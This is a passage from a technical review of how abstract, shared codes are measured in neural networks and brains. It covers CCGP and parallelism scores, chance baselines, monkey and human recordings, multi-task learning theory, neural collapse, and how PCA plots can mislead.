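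The formula assumes that the threshold sits halfway between the means in task B. A standard CCGP test keeps the threshold from task A, so transfer can fail even if the directions match. Suppose task B adds 5 to the first coordinate of the shared code, putting its means at 6 for "large" and 4 for "small". The parallelism score is still 1, but the probe from task A labels everything in task B as large and scores 50%. Subtracting each task's average activation vector before training and testing fixes this if each task has equal numbers of large and small samples. If transfer succeeds only after this step, the tasks share a direction but not a threshold.

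Transfer can also be poor because the variable is weakly encoded in the new task. If the means in task B are only half a standard deviation apart, the error is 40% even at α = 1. A probe trained in task B would do no better with the same noise, so CCGP should be compared with ordinary decoding in the test task as well as with chance.

Yang and colleagues also show what determines α. With v = ±1 for size and t = ±1 for task, any arrangement of four means can be written as

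mean = m + v·s + t·c + vt·i,

where m, s, c and i are fixed vectors. The vector s is the part of the size code that stays the same across tasks, and i is the part that flips between them. The coding direction is 2(s + i) in one task and 2(s − i) in the other. If these are equally long,

α = (‖s‖² − ‖i‖²) / (‖s‖² + ‖i‖²).

The shared code has no flipping part, and the reversed code has only a flipping part. In the separate code, s is (0.5, 0, 0.5) and i is (0.5, 0, −0.5), which gives α = 0. So even separate codes have a common part, and a probe trained on both tasks uses its direction when it adds the first and third coordinates.

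A small flipping part does little harm and can be useful. Adding i = (0, 0, 0.5) to the shared code lowers the parallelism score to 0.6. With little noise, CCGP stays at 1, and a linear probe can now separate the classes in all three balanced dichotomies, so shattering dimensionality rises to 1. A layer can therefore have a well-shared variable and still support many other distinctions.

### What counts as chance

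A CCGP of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary arrangement of the same conditions would score. Bernardi and colleagues use two null models, each to answer a different question.

One control is a shuffle, in which they assign every trial to a random condition, separately for each neuron, and rerun the analysis. This destroys almost everything except each neuron's overall distribution of firing rates, so it tests whether the data carry any information about the conditions. They use it for ordinary decoding and the parallelism score.

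For CCGP, Bernardi and colleagues use a geometric random model, which keeps the conditions distinct but places them at random. The model draws a new mean for each condition from a distribution that is the same in every direction, then rescales the means to preserve their total variance. It moves each condition's cloud of trials to its new mean and shuffles the neuron labels, which changes the cloud's orientation but not its shape. Variables usually remain decodable in this arrangement, but they are abstract only by chance. Repeating the procedure many times shows how much the score varies by chance, and the paper's error bars are drawn at two standard deviations.

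The choice matters most when there is little noise, as in many simulated networks. In a layer of 100 units, two random coding directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 or −0.1. If the means are four standard deviations apart, a cosine of 0.1 gives a transfer accuracy of 58%, according to the formula above. If they are 40 standard deviations apart, the same cosine gives 98%, and a cosine of −0.1 gives 2%. Shuffling the trials would not show that such extreme scores can arise by chance, because it brings the condition means together and produces scores close to 50%. The parallelism score would show that the directions are poorly aligned, since it would still be only 0.1.

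Such accidents are more likely when there are few tasks. Two tasks give only one angle to measure, and swapping the training and test tasks doesn't provide a second, because the cosine is the same both ways. Ten tasks give 45 angles, and a random code is unlikely to align all of them.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses a similar pair of nulls. It shuffles the labels to set the chance level for shattering dimensionality. For CCGP and parallelism, it randomly shuffles the dimensions of the activation vectors separately for each condition, which breaks any common coding direction.

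Bernardi and colleagues advise against using the scores of the arbitrary dichotomies as the null distribution, because the dichotomies overlap and their scores are correlated. These scores show where a variable ranks among the alternatives, but they don't give the probability of getting its score by chance.

### Digits and monkeys

Bernardi and colleagues' digit network is a good check on these measures because the right answer is known. The network was trained on parity and size, and nothing in the pictures favoured those groupings over others, apart from accidental resemblances between digits. Ordinary decoding couldn't single out the two trained variables, since shattering dimensionality was 0.96. CCGP was significant only for those two, and the parallelism score identified the same pair.

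The monkey experiment is harder to interpret because nobody knows in advance which variables the brain encodes. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four pictures and had to keep holding a button or release it. Correct responses to two of the pictures earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the hidden context changed without warning, and the rules changed with it. Once the monkeys had seen how the change affected one picture, they responded correctly to the others more often than chance, so they had apparently learned that the four rules change together.

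Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, and context, reward and action are three of the 35 balanced dichotomies. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. In the 0.9 seconds around the appearance of a new picture, most dichotomies of the previous trial's conditions were decodable, but few were in an abstract format. Context and reward were abstract in all three areas. Action was abstract in both prefrontal areas. In the hippocampus, it was decodable but not abstract.

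Before the picture appeared, context could be decoded from the anterior cingulate with an accuracy of about 0.9, and its CCGP was about 0.8. Decoding was just as accurate in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after the picture appeared, but CCGP there was at chance, even though the probe had been trained on three of the four conditions in each context.

Looking for clusters would also have led to the wrong conclusion, because a shared code doesn't require them. Many people look for them in a plot because putting all the conditions from one context close together is the simplest way to make context abstract. In the shared toy code, "A, large" is 6 away from "B, large" but only 2 away from "A, small", so the points don't cluster by size. Bernardi and colleagues found that a test for clustering would have identified context as abstract only in the hippocampus and missed it in both prefrontal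 areas.

The recordings also had high shattering dimensionality, from 0.70 to 0.75 before the picture and from 0.88 to 0.89 after it. To test whether a perfectly orderly code could produce these values, the researchers simulated conditions at the corners of a box whose length, width and height represented context, reward and action, and adjusted all three to reproduce the measured CCGP. In all three areas, the real shattering dimensionality was higher than in any of 100 simulations. The brain's code therefore seems to resemble the slightly distorted version of the shared toy code, which keeps the main variables abstract while leaving other distinctions readable.

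CCGP was also related to behaviour. The researchers trained probes on correct trials and tested them on held-out correct trials and on errors:

| Drop in score for context on error trials | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal | Anterior cingulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCGP | 0.107 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Ordinary decoding | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.053 |

All three drops in CCGP on errors were statistically significant, and none of the drops in decoding were. But in the two prefrontal areas the drops were almost the same size, and the decoding estimates were less certain, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, compared with about 0.03 for CCGP. The data show that CCGP falls on errors, but they are too imprecise to show that decoding stays the same. They therefore don't establish that errors affect the format of the code while leaving the information intact.

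Scanning all the dichotomies can also reveal a variable that nobody was looking for. In Fascianelli and colleagues' study of two equally accurate monkeys, the one whose rule code wasn't abstract during the cue had an abstract code for the cue's shape instead. This led the researchers to re-examine the animals' behaviour, and they found a matching difference in reaction times that they had overlooked. With only two animals, the match could be a coincidence.

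### A code that became shared with learning

Wójcik and colleagues recorded from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, starting on their first day on a new task. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze still while a colour and then a shape appeared. Blue followed by a square and green followed by a diamond brought a reward, but the other two combinations did not. Over several weeks, colour, shape and the shape's width, which was irrelevant, became harder to decode, and shattering dimensionality fell. The combination's reward status remained as decodable as before, and the code for it generalized increasingly well across conditions.

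This last result has a confound. A monkey that expects a reward may get ready to drink after every rewarded combination. Neurons that encode the expectation or the preparation would produce a high CCGP without encoding any rule about colours and shapes. Holding out some conditions doesn't remove this confound, because it is present in all of them.

To address this, the researchers ran a second experiment with two more colours, pink and khaki, which signalled the same two rules about shapes as blue and green. They trained a classifier to tell blue from green and tested whether it could tell pink from khaki, then did the reverse. They used only neural activity from before the shape appeared, when the monkey could not yet know whether a reward was coming.

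The rule signalled by the colour was about equally decodable early and late in learning, so ordinary decoding alone would not have revealed any change. But transfer between the colour pairs rose significantly, and by the last stage it was as good as ordinary decoding. Individual neurons changed in the same way. The correlation between a neuron's preference for one rule in the old colours and in the new ones rose from −0.15, which was not significantly different from zero, to 0.37.

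The evidence has limits. The researchers moved their electrodes before every session, so they compared different neurons at each stage, and they pooled the data from the two animals. The main increase in transfer had a one-sided p-value of 0.023.

Failing to find a difference between tasks can also be weak evidence that none exists. In *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, a classifier of monkeys' motor decisions trained on one task also worked on similar tasks, with no significant loss of accuracy. But the analysis used only three sessions for each of three monkeys. In two of the monkeys, the estimated differences between tasks were very large by the usual standards (a Cohen's f above 1, where 0.4 counts as large), but did not reach significance with so few sessions. The transfer is good evidence that the tasks share something, but the study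 can't show that the code is equally good in all of them.

Decisions about movement raise the same problem as rewards. If a choice requires the same movement in every task, a code for the movement will transfer as well as a code for the decision. The colour-sorting tasks of Tafazoli and colleagues avoided this problem because they required different eye movements, so a movement code would not have transferred between them.

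### Scores below chance

In one simulation, Wójcik and colleagues built an artificial population much like the reversed toy code. Its neurons responded only to whether a colour and shape formed a rewarded combination. CCGP for colour and for shape was below chance. Blue means a reward with squares but not with diamonds, so a colour classifier trained on squares gets the colours of diamonds backwards.

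Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, report below-chance scores in people. They recorded 726 neurons in the hippocampus of 21 patients with epilepsy, who used a joystick to chase prey around a screen. On many trials there were two prey, and the player chose which to pursue. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the neurons' activity whether the player's own avatar was on the left or the right of the screen. They then tested it on where the prey were:

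| Trained on the position of | Tested on the position of | CCGP |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar | Chosen prey | 0.73 |
| Avatar | Unchosen prey | 0.32 |
| Chosen prey | Unchosen prey | 0.26 |
| Player's gaze | Avatar | 0.79 |
| Player's gaze | Chosen prey | 0.62 |
| Player's gaze | Unchosen prey | 0.44 |

All of these except the last differed significantly from chance. The researchers interpret the scores of 0.32 and 0.26 as a reversed axis, where activity that means "left" for the avatar means "right" for the unchosen prey. Such a code would let the brain use the same neurons for both positions while keeping them distinct.

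There is a less interesting explanation. The avatar and the prey are on the screen at the same time, so the researchers sorted the same neural activity once by the avatar's position and again by the position of each prey. Imagine neurons that respond only to the avatar, with average activity L when it is on the left and R when it is on the right. If the prey is on the same side as the avatar a fraction q of the time, the average activity is qL + (1 − q)R when the prey is on the left and qR + (1 − q)L when it is on the right. The difference is

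(2q − 1)(L − R).

This is the avatar's coding direction multiplied by a number. If the chosen prey is on the avatar's side 70% of the time, these neurons will seem to encode the prey in the same direction as the avatar, at 40% of the strength. If the unchosen prey is on the avatar's side 40% of the time, they will seem to encode it in the opposite direction. Both the transfer and the reversal would appear even if no neuron responded to the prey.

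The percentages are invented, but the player spends the game chasing one prey, so the prey's position is bound to be correlated with the avatar's. When the researchers measured the tuning of single neurons, they used a regression that allows for correlated positions. For CCGP, however, they used average firing rates in each region of the screen, and their null model only shuffled the left and right labels. That shuffle removes transfer whether it comes from a shared code or from correlated positions, so comparing the results with the null model can't distinguish the two.

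Another result from the study makes a full reversal doubtful. The researchers compared each neuron's map of the avatar's position with its map of the unchosen prey's position, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.04. Nearly opposite maps would have given a clearly negative average, so any reversal probably concerns the broad contrast between left and right rather than the maps as a whole.

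Researchers could use the recordings to check this in two ways. They could balance the data so that the prey is as often on the avatar's side as on the opposite side, which makes q equal to 0.5 and removes the spurious coding direction. They could also use the players' actual movements to simulate neurons that respond only to the avatar, then run the same CCGP analysis on them. If the simulated neurons also scored around 0.73 for the chosen prey and 0.32 for the unchosen one, the real scores would not be evidence of a shared or reversed code.

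## What training on several tasks does to the hidden layer

A high CCGP or parallelism score is informative only if the network could easily have scored low. For a network trained on several tasks, a low score is often unlikely, because ordinary training tends to produce a shared code for a variable that the tasks all depend on. In some settings, researchers have proved that the best possible network must have such a code.

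### Why several outputs favour a shared code

A network usually computes each output from a weighted sum of the same last-layer activations, as a linear probe would. If two outputs depend on size, errors on either task strengthen any direction in the activations that helps to encode size. A direction that serves both tasks is therefore trained on the examples of both, whereas if each task had its own code for size, the network would have to learn size twice.

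Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, turn this intuition into a count of dimensions. Suppose P yes-or-no tasks depend on D variables. Each task draws a flat boundary through the space of the variables, and the correct answer aₖ is +1 on one side and −1 on the other. If the outputs are plain weighted sums of the activation vector h, the error on one input is

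½ Σ (aₖ − wₖ·h)²,

where the sum runs over the tasks. This error is zero only if every answer is a weighted sum of the activations, so training strengthens the directions in h that follow the answers. Ten tasks have ten answers, but if they all depend on the same five variables, the answers are correlated and vary mostly along five directions. In general, the number of strengthened directions is roughly the smaller of P and D. With fewer tasks than variables, the layer can ignore part of the variable space. With more, the tasks have to share directions.

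### Starting from inputs without a shared code

A network could get a shared code from its inputs, so Johnston and Fusi built inputs without one. They took five variables and trained a separate network to scramble them into as many dimensions as possible without losing information. The scrambled inputs occupied nearly 200 dimensions, and each activated only about 4% of the units. A linear probe could already solve the tasks from these inputs, so the main network could solve them without reorganising the inputs. But a probe trained on inputs from one half of the variables' range did much worse on inputs from the other half.

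The researchers then trained networks on different numbers of random tasks and tested the last hidden layer in two ways. Both tests train a probe on half of the range and test it on the other half. In the first, the probe learns a yes-or-no task with a new random boundary. In the second, it predicts the value of a variable, which is harder because the network itself only ever received yes-or-no answers. With ten networks for each number of tasks, the scores passed these thresholds:

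| Training tasks | Tasks needed for 90% classifier accuracy | Tasks needed for a regression r² of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| Unequal numbers of yes and no answers | 9 | 9 |
| Each task covers only part of the range | 14 | 14 |
| Each example comes with the answer to one task | 11 | 14 |

When the network was trained on a single task, its activation vectors collapsed onto a line. The network had discarded most of the information, so probes for other tasks did poorly even on the half of the range they were trained on.

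The kind of task matters as well as the number of tasks. Johnston and Fusi also divided the space of variables into a grid and randomly assigned each cell to "yes" or "no". The answers to two such tasks are barely correlated, so the variables no longer give the network a simpler way to solve them, and networks trained only on grid tasks did not develop a strongly abstract code. Networks trained on 15 ordinary tasks still had one when they also had to learn more than 45 grid tasks.

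The two tests can also give different results. With inputs that folded back on themselves many times, a classifier still transferred well, but regression stayed at chance for the most folded inputs. A layer's broad distinction between large and small can therefore transfer even when its scale of sizes does not.

Tasks that interfere with one another can favour separate codes. In *Geometry of Shared Representations*, Henselman-Petrusek, Segert and colleagues (2019) studied networks that could respond to several features of an input through several outputs. For example, a person might name a colour aloud while pointing to indicate a word. If naming and pointing share one code for colour, the colour also affects the pointing. Their theory predicts shared codes in networks that practise one task at a time and separate codes in networks that practise several at once. A measure of how far the codes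 had separated identified which training a network had received with over 95% accuracy. Johnston and Fusi's networks also gave several answers at once, but every output responded to every input, so the networks did not need to stop one answer from affecting another output.

### When the variables must be recoverable

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) prove in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* that a network that performs enough tasks well has to encode the variables behind them. Their network receives t noisy observations of a point x with D coordinates, transformed by a fixed function that maps different points to different outputs. For each task k, it outputs the probability pₖ that x lies on the "yes" side of a flat boundary cₖ·x = bₖ. The proof requires the noise to be greater than zero and the probabilities to be correct given the observations. The vectors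 cₖ, which set the directions the boundaries face, must also span all D dimensions, which takes at least D tasks.

The noise matters because it makes the probabilities informative. Without noise, a perfect network would be certain of every answer, which shows only which side of the boundary x is on. With noise, a point near the boundary gets a probability near 50% and a distant one gets a probability near 0% or 100%. If cₖ has length 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the distance to the boundary is

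cₖ·μ − bₖ = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(pₖ),

where μ is the best estimate of x from the observations and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Enough of these distances determine μ, just as the distances from two walls determine a position in a room.

For example, suppose σ/√t is 0.1. The first task is to decide whether x₁ is positive. The network outputs 84%, which corresponds to one standard deviation, so x₁ is about 0.1. The second task is to decide whether 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ is positive. The network outputs 97.7%, which corresponds to two standard deviations, so the weighted sum is about 0.2. The two outputs together therefore give x₂ as about (0.2 − 0.06)/0.8 = 0.175, even though no task tests x₂ alone.

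If the hidden layer feeds the outputs through an S-shaped function, as is common, that function nearly cancels Φ⁻¹, so a linear probe can recover μ from the hidden layer. When the boundaries are random and there are many more tasks than variables, the directions for different variables also become perpendicular.

This result makes a successful probe weaker evidence that the hidden layer encodes x, because the formula uses only the network's outputs. A probe that recovers x from the last hidden layer may be detecting only the outputs the network is about to produce. Training a second probe on the outputs would show how much information about x the hidden layer adds.

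The result is fairly robust even though real networks don't output perfect probabilities. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the error in the recovered position shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks. Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on tasks with two variables. A probe trained on three quadrants of the space predicted positions in the fourth with a median r² of 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a probe trained on all four. With more variables, transfer was poor when there were fewer tasks than variables. Small transformers based on GPT-2 did almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as variables. Extra noise during training improved transfer, even though it lowered accuracy on the tasks. But noise isn't always necessary, since Johnston and Fusi's networks had none.

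### When an abstract code is guaranteed

*A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2026) derives the exact geometry of the hidden layer for a simpler case, in which each output directly gives the value of one variable. The network has one hidden layer and q outputs, each with a correct answer of +1 or −1. The training data contain every combination of answers equally often, and training minimises the squared error plus small penalties on the squared weights. The inputs for different conditions are either unrelated or already partly share the structure of the answers.

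If the layer has at least 2q units that replace negative values with zero (ReLU units), every network with the lowest possible loss has a parallelism score of exactly 1. For two inputs with activation vectors h and h′ and correct answers y and y′,

h·h′ = b(q + y·y′),

where b is a positive constant. With two outputs, the dot product is 4b if both answers match, 2b if one matches and 0 if neither does. The squared distance between two conditions is then 4b if they differ in one answer and 8b if they differ in both, so the four conditions form a square. This is the shared toy code from earlier, except that size and task are equally far apart. With more outputs, the square becomes a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

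The original arrangement of the inputs affects only the constant b. All examples with the same answers end up at the same point, however different they were at the start. Successful training is therefore expected to produce an abstract code for the trained outputs, such as parity and size in the digit network, so finding one is not evidence that the network learned a variable without being trained on it.

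The result extends to other nonlinearities if the layer is very wide, but individual units can respond quite differently. With ReLU, each active unit responds to only one variable. With tanh, an S-shaped function that can also be negative, units generally respond to mixtures. A search for single units devoted to size would find them in the ReLU network but not in the tanh network, although both layers share size equally well.

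The guarantee applies to networks that reach the lowest possible loss, which real training may not achieve. It can also fail if the inputs vary more along irrelevant directions than along those that carry the variables. For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues prove only that the abstract solution is a local minimum, so small changes to the weights can't improve it, but a better solution might exist elsewhere.

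### How well the coding directions align

Yang and colleagues explain why real networks often fall short of perfect alignment. They solve the training of a simplified network in which units only add up their weighted inputs, with two variables and balanced data. As before, the code for size has a part s that stays the same across tasks and a part i that flips between them. Let ν be the ratio ‖i‖²/‖s‖², so that the alignment is α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). The inputs have one such ratio, νₓ, and the training targets have another, νᵧ. With one hidden layer, the alignment at the end of training is

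α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ)).

One of their simulations used νₓ = 0.39 and νᵧ = 0.08, which gives a final alignment of 0.70, between that of the inputs (0.44) and that of the targets (0.85). By the earlier formula for transfer error, if the class means were four standard deviations apart, a probe trained on one task would misclassify about 8% of examples from the other.

If each output represents a single variable, the targets have no flipping part and the final alignment is 1, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' result. But the alignment is also 1 if the inputs have no flipping part, whatever the targets are. A shared code in the hidden layer may therefore come from the data, so the parallelism score of the raw inputs is an essential baseline. A language model's targets are less tidy because the next word in a text is partly random, so the formula doesn't guarantee perfect alignment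 even when training succeeds.

Depth moves the alignment towards that of the targets. With L hidden layers, the last layer's ratio is

ν = νₓ^(1/(L+1)) · νᵧ^(L/(L+1)).

With five hidden layers and the same inputs and targets, the alignment would be 0.54 in the first layer and 0.81 in the last. If the targets were less aligned than the inputs, depth would lower the alignment instead.

The size of the initial weights affects how the alignment changes during training but not its final value. In the usual case, where the inputs and targets together favour the common part, very small initial weights let the alignment rise close to 1 and stay there for a long time before it falls to its final value. With large initial weights, it barely exceeds the final value. Two networks with the same data and final geometry can therefore have very different scores if a researcher stops training before they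 reach that geometry. Yang and colleagues found the predicted patterns in small image networks, with 20 training runs per setting. Peak alignment fell as the initial weights grew, and final alignment rose with depth.

They also looked for the effect of depth in recordings from macaques, comparing V4, a middle stage of the visual system, with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later one. The stimuli were boats, tables, fruits and animals, which differ in whether they are natural and whether they have limbs (counting table legs). With equal numbers of recording sites, alignment was about 0.68 higher in IT for both properties. Probes also transferred better in IT, with accuracies of 0.60 for limbs and 0.66 for naturalness, compared with 0.37 and 0.39 in V4. The V4 scores are below chance, so the properties' coding directions partly reverse between contexts in that area. But each property has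 only one pair of directions to compare, so a different choice of categories might give a different result.

Nonlinearities make alignment worse. For very wide layers with either an S-shaped nonlinearity or a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values or sets them to zero, Yang and colleagues prove that

α after the nonlinearity = A × α before it,

where A is between 0 and 1. A parallelism score therefore depends on whether the researcher measures it before or after this step. In their theory, ReLU also makes the inputs matter more during training. Even if the targets have no flipping part, the alignment before the nonlinearity reaches 1 only if νₓ is at most 1. For two variables, this matches Wang and colleagues' condition on the inputs, since unrelated inputs have a νₓ of exactly 1.

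To test the effect in trained models, the researchers removed the nonlinearity from the processing block just before the layer they were measuring, without changing the rest of the model. In DINOv3, this improved or preserved the alignment of an object's shape code across colours in every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, they studied 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs for each. Alignment rose in all 18 directions, from an average of 0.207 to 0.242. Average probe accuracy on unseen word pairs rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, though it fell slightly for French to Spanish.

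The probe can be 94% accurate even though the average alignment is only 0.207, because it learns from 40 word pairs at once, while the alignment is measured between individual pairs. The difference between *water* and *agua* includes much that is specific to those words, which lowers the alignment. If these word-specific parts are unrelated across pairs, averaging the 40 differences mostly cancels them and gives a direction with a cosine of about 0.96 to the shared one.

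### Neural collapse

Researchers often keep training image classifiers after the networks get every training example right. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase in three types of network on seven datasets. In the last hidden layer, each class's activation vectors moved closer to their class mean. The class means moved towards equal distances from the overall mean, with the same angle between every pair. For C classes, the cosine of that angle is −1/(C − 1), so the means end up opposite each other with two classes and about 96 degrees apart with ten. The researchers call this neural collapse.

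A common theoretical model of collapse treats the last layer's activation vectors as numbers that training can set freely. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that collapse is then the best solution for the standard training losses. The model doesn't include the content of the images, so the same arrangement would be best even if the labels were random. We should therefore expect clean separation by a trained label in the last layer, and on the training images this separation doesn't show that the label corresponds to anything real.

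The choice of outputs can also determine whether a variable looks shared. In the toy example, a network can identify the size and task of all four conditions with either two yes-or-no outputs or a single label with four options. With two outputs, one for size and one for task, the ideal arrangement is a square, and size has a parallelism score of 1. With a single label, full collapse puts the conditions at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The arrow from "small" to "large" in task A is then perpendicular to the one in task B, so the score is 0.

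A third option is to use the same two labels, "large" and "small", in both tasks. Full collapse then puts "A, large" and "B, large" at the same point, so a probe for size transfers perfectly, but this is because the two conditions share a label.

Collapse is often only partial. On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, the variation within classes fell to about one ten-thousandth of the variation between them. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that on a reduced version of ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, the variation within classes remained larger than the variation between them. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within a normal length of training on two image and two text datasets.

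Collapse on the training data may also not carry over to new data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports this for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and describes settings where stronger collapse in training went with worse performance on new images or new tasks. Plots and scores should therefore use held-out inputs. Separation on those inputs shows that the network learned to recognise the class, but the class is still a label that the researcher supplied.

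### Looking beyond the trained labels

A variable that was never used as a label is a better test. Complete collapse would erase all differences within a class, so it can't explain why an untrained variable survives there. The variable may be left over from the input. Johnston and Fusi's regression test is stronger than most because its inputs were deliberately non-abstract and the network never received the variables' values.

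Held-out combinations are also more informative if the network itself has never seen them. An ordinary CCGP test holds out conditions only from the probe, and the network's training may already have pulled those conditions into place. A researcher could instead train the network without any examples of "B, large" and check where they land. In a shared code, their mean should be close to

mean(B, small) + mean(A, large) − mean(A, small).

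In the shared toy code, this gives (−1, −3, 0) + (1, 3, 0) − (−1, 3, 0) = (1, −3, 0), which is the correct position.

Earlier layers are further from the labels, so a shared code there is less likely to be a by-product of the output format. But *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* describes collapse in intermediate layers too, and finds that networks trained to predict quantities preserve the correlations between their targets. In Yang and colleagues' theory, early layers stay closest to the inputs, so any alignment there may come from the data.

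Johnston and Fusi tested whether the hidden layer's code is useful beyond the tasks a network was trained on. They took networks trained on ten tasks and gave a linear classifier a few examples of a new task. The classifier learned almost as well from the hidden layer as it would have from the five variables themselves, even when it had to generalise to the untrained half of the range.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models were given only code numbers for the cities, not their coordinates. Models trained on a single task arranged the cities in quite different ways. Models trained on two or three tasks resembled one another much more, even if they had no task in common. Their similarity in the later layers was about 0.85, where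 1 means the same arrangement up to rotation and scaling. The paper also shows that sharing between tasks can fail when the network has to learn about something new.

Park then took a model trained on all seven of his tasks and trained it further on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, using new examples from one task at a time. When the examples were questions about angles, the model could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but when they were questions about distances, it could use the new cities only for distances. So a network can have a shared map of the cities it was originally trained on and still fail to add new ones in a form that every task can use.

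## Principal components and what they leave out

Researchers often plot the activation vectors before they calculate any scores, and many draw conclusions directly from the plot. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that reduced data to a few dimensions and plotted the result. In 46 of the papers, researchers interpreted or compared several clusters, and some treated visible separation as an informal statistical test. Most of the papers used PCA, which keeps the directions with the most variance. PCA can leave out a variable that all tasks share, because such a variable can account for very little of the variance.

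### How PCA chooses its directions

PCA first subtracts the average activation vector from every vector, which centres the cloud of points on the origin. The covariance matrix then summarises the shape of the cloud. For N centred vectors it is

C = (1/N) Σ hhᵀ,

where the sum runs over the vectors. C has one row and one column per unit. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries measure how strongly two units vary together.

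If u is a direction of length 1, the variance of the points along it is uᵀCu. The first principal component is the direction that makes this as large as possible. Turning u very slightly towards a perpendicular direction w changes the variance by an amount proportional to wᵀCu. At the maximum this must be zero for every such w, so Cu can only point along u itself:

Cu = λu.

A direction u with this property is an eigenvector of C, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along u. Each later component is the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. The share of variance that component k explains is λₖ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

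The calculation uses no labels and nothing about the data except C. Clouds with very different shapes can therefore have the same components. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate this with a featureless oval cloud, a mixture of several clouds and the outline of a dinosaur, all with identical principal components.

### The three toy codes in a PCA plot

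The means in the toy example are already centred, and no two coordinates vary together, so the variances can be read off directly. Ignoring noise, they are:

| Code | Variance of the three coordinates | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1, 9, 0 | Task (90%) | Size (10%) |
| Separate | 0.5, 9, 0.5 | Task (90%) | A tie (5% each) |
| Reversed | 1, 9, 0 | Task (90%) | Size, with its sign flipped in task B (10%) |

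A plot of the first component alone would show two clusters, one per task, but not size. Adding the second component reveals size in the shared code. In the reversed code, the size labels swap sides between tasks, which is visible when the points are coloured by size and marked by task. Two components are enough for these two variables. If the layer encoded one more variable with a variance above 1, size would drop to the third component and disappear from a two-component plot.

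The separate code is more troublesome. Its two size coordinates tie, and so does every direction between them, so random noise in the sample determines which one PCA returns. The plot depends entirely on this accident:

| Second component | Large and small in task A | Large and small in task B | What the plot suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | Only task A encodes size |
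| (0, 0, 1) | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 | Only task B encodes size |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 0.71 and −0.71 | 0.71 and −0.71 | A shared code |
| (1, 0, −1)/√2 | 0.71 and −0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 | A reversed code |

The two directions that encode size are perpendicular, but none of these plots shows this. Task takes up one axis, leaving only the other for both size directions, so they can only look parallel, opposite or absent. Each plot still explains 95% of the variance.

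Quantitative tests go wrong in the same way if researchers run them after reducing the data's dimensionality. With (1, 0, 1)/√2 as the second component, a size probe trained on task A in the two-dimensional data transfers perfectly to task B. CCGP and the parallelism score are then both 1, although in the full space they are 0.5 and 0.

An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but a near tie is enough. The warning sign is that the second and third components explain almost the same share of the variance. Running PCA on two random halves of the data is a simple check, because a component that depends on noise will usually point in a different direction in each half. A clear winner isn't necessarily better, however. If size were encoded 10% more strongly in task B, PCA would reliably choose (0, 0, 1), and the plot would suggest that task A doesn't encode size. (The number of samples in each condition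 also affects the variances.)

### Easy variables take up more of the variance

In the toy example, task has nine times the variance of size, and such gaps also occur in trained networks. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. It had one output for an easy feature (the value of a single input) and another for a hard feature (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). The features were statistically independent, and the network learned to compute both perfectly on new lists.

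Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components has two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with the values of the hard feature mixed in both. Anyone who saw only this plot would conclude that the network computed something much simpler than it did.

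The researchers also replaced the layer's activation vectors with versions that kept only the leading components. With two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but it performed at chance on the hard feature until the researchers kept at least four. Training the network on more easy features pushed the hard one into later and later components.

Equal accuracy doesn't imply equal variance, although every trained output accounts for the same share of the variance in the ideal networks that Wang and colleagues analysed.

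Lampinen and colleagues traced the gap to two causes: networks learn easy features sooner, and the features they learn first tend to take up more variance. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close.

The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. It can also check for the first without the second and for the second without the first, then combine the results. These methods produce different intermediate signals, and a network may spread its variance over many of them. The researchers therefore measured how much variance all the patterns of the four relevant inputs explained together, which includes any intermediate signals that depend only on those inputs. Measuring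 variance this way still left a large gap, but the gap vanished when the network had also learned the hard feature first.

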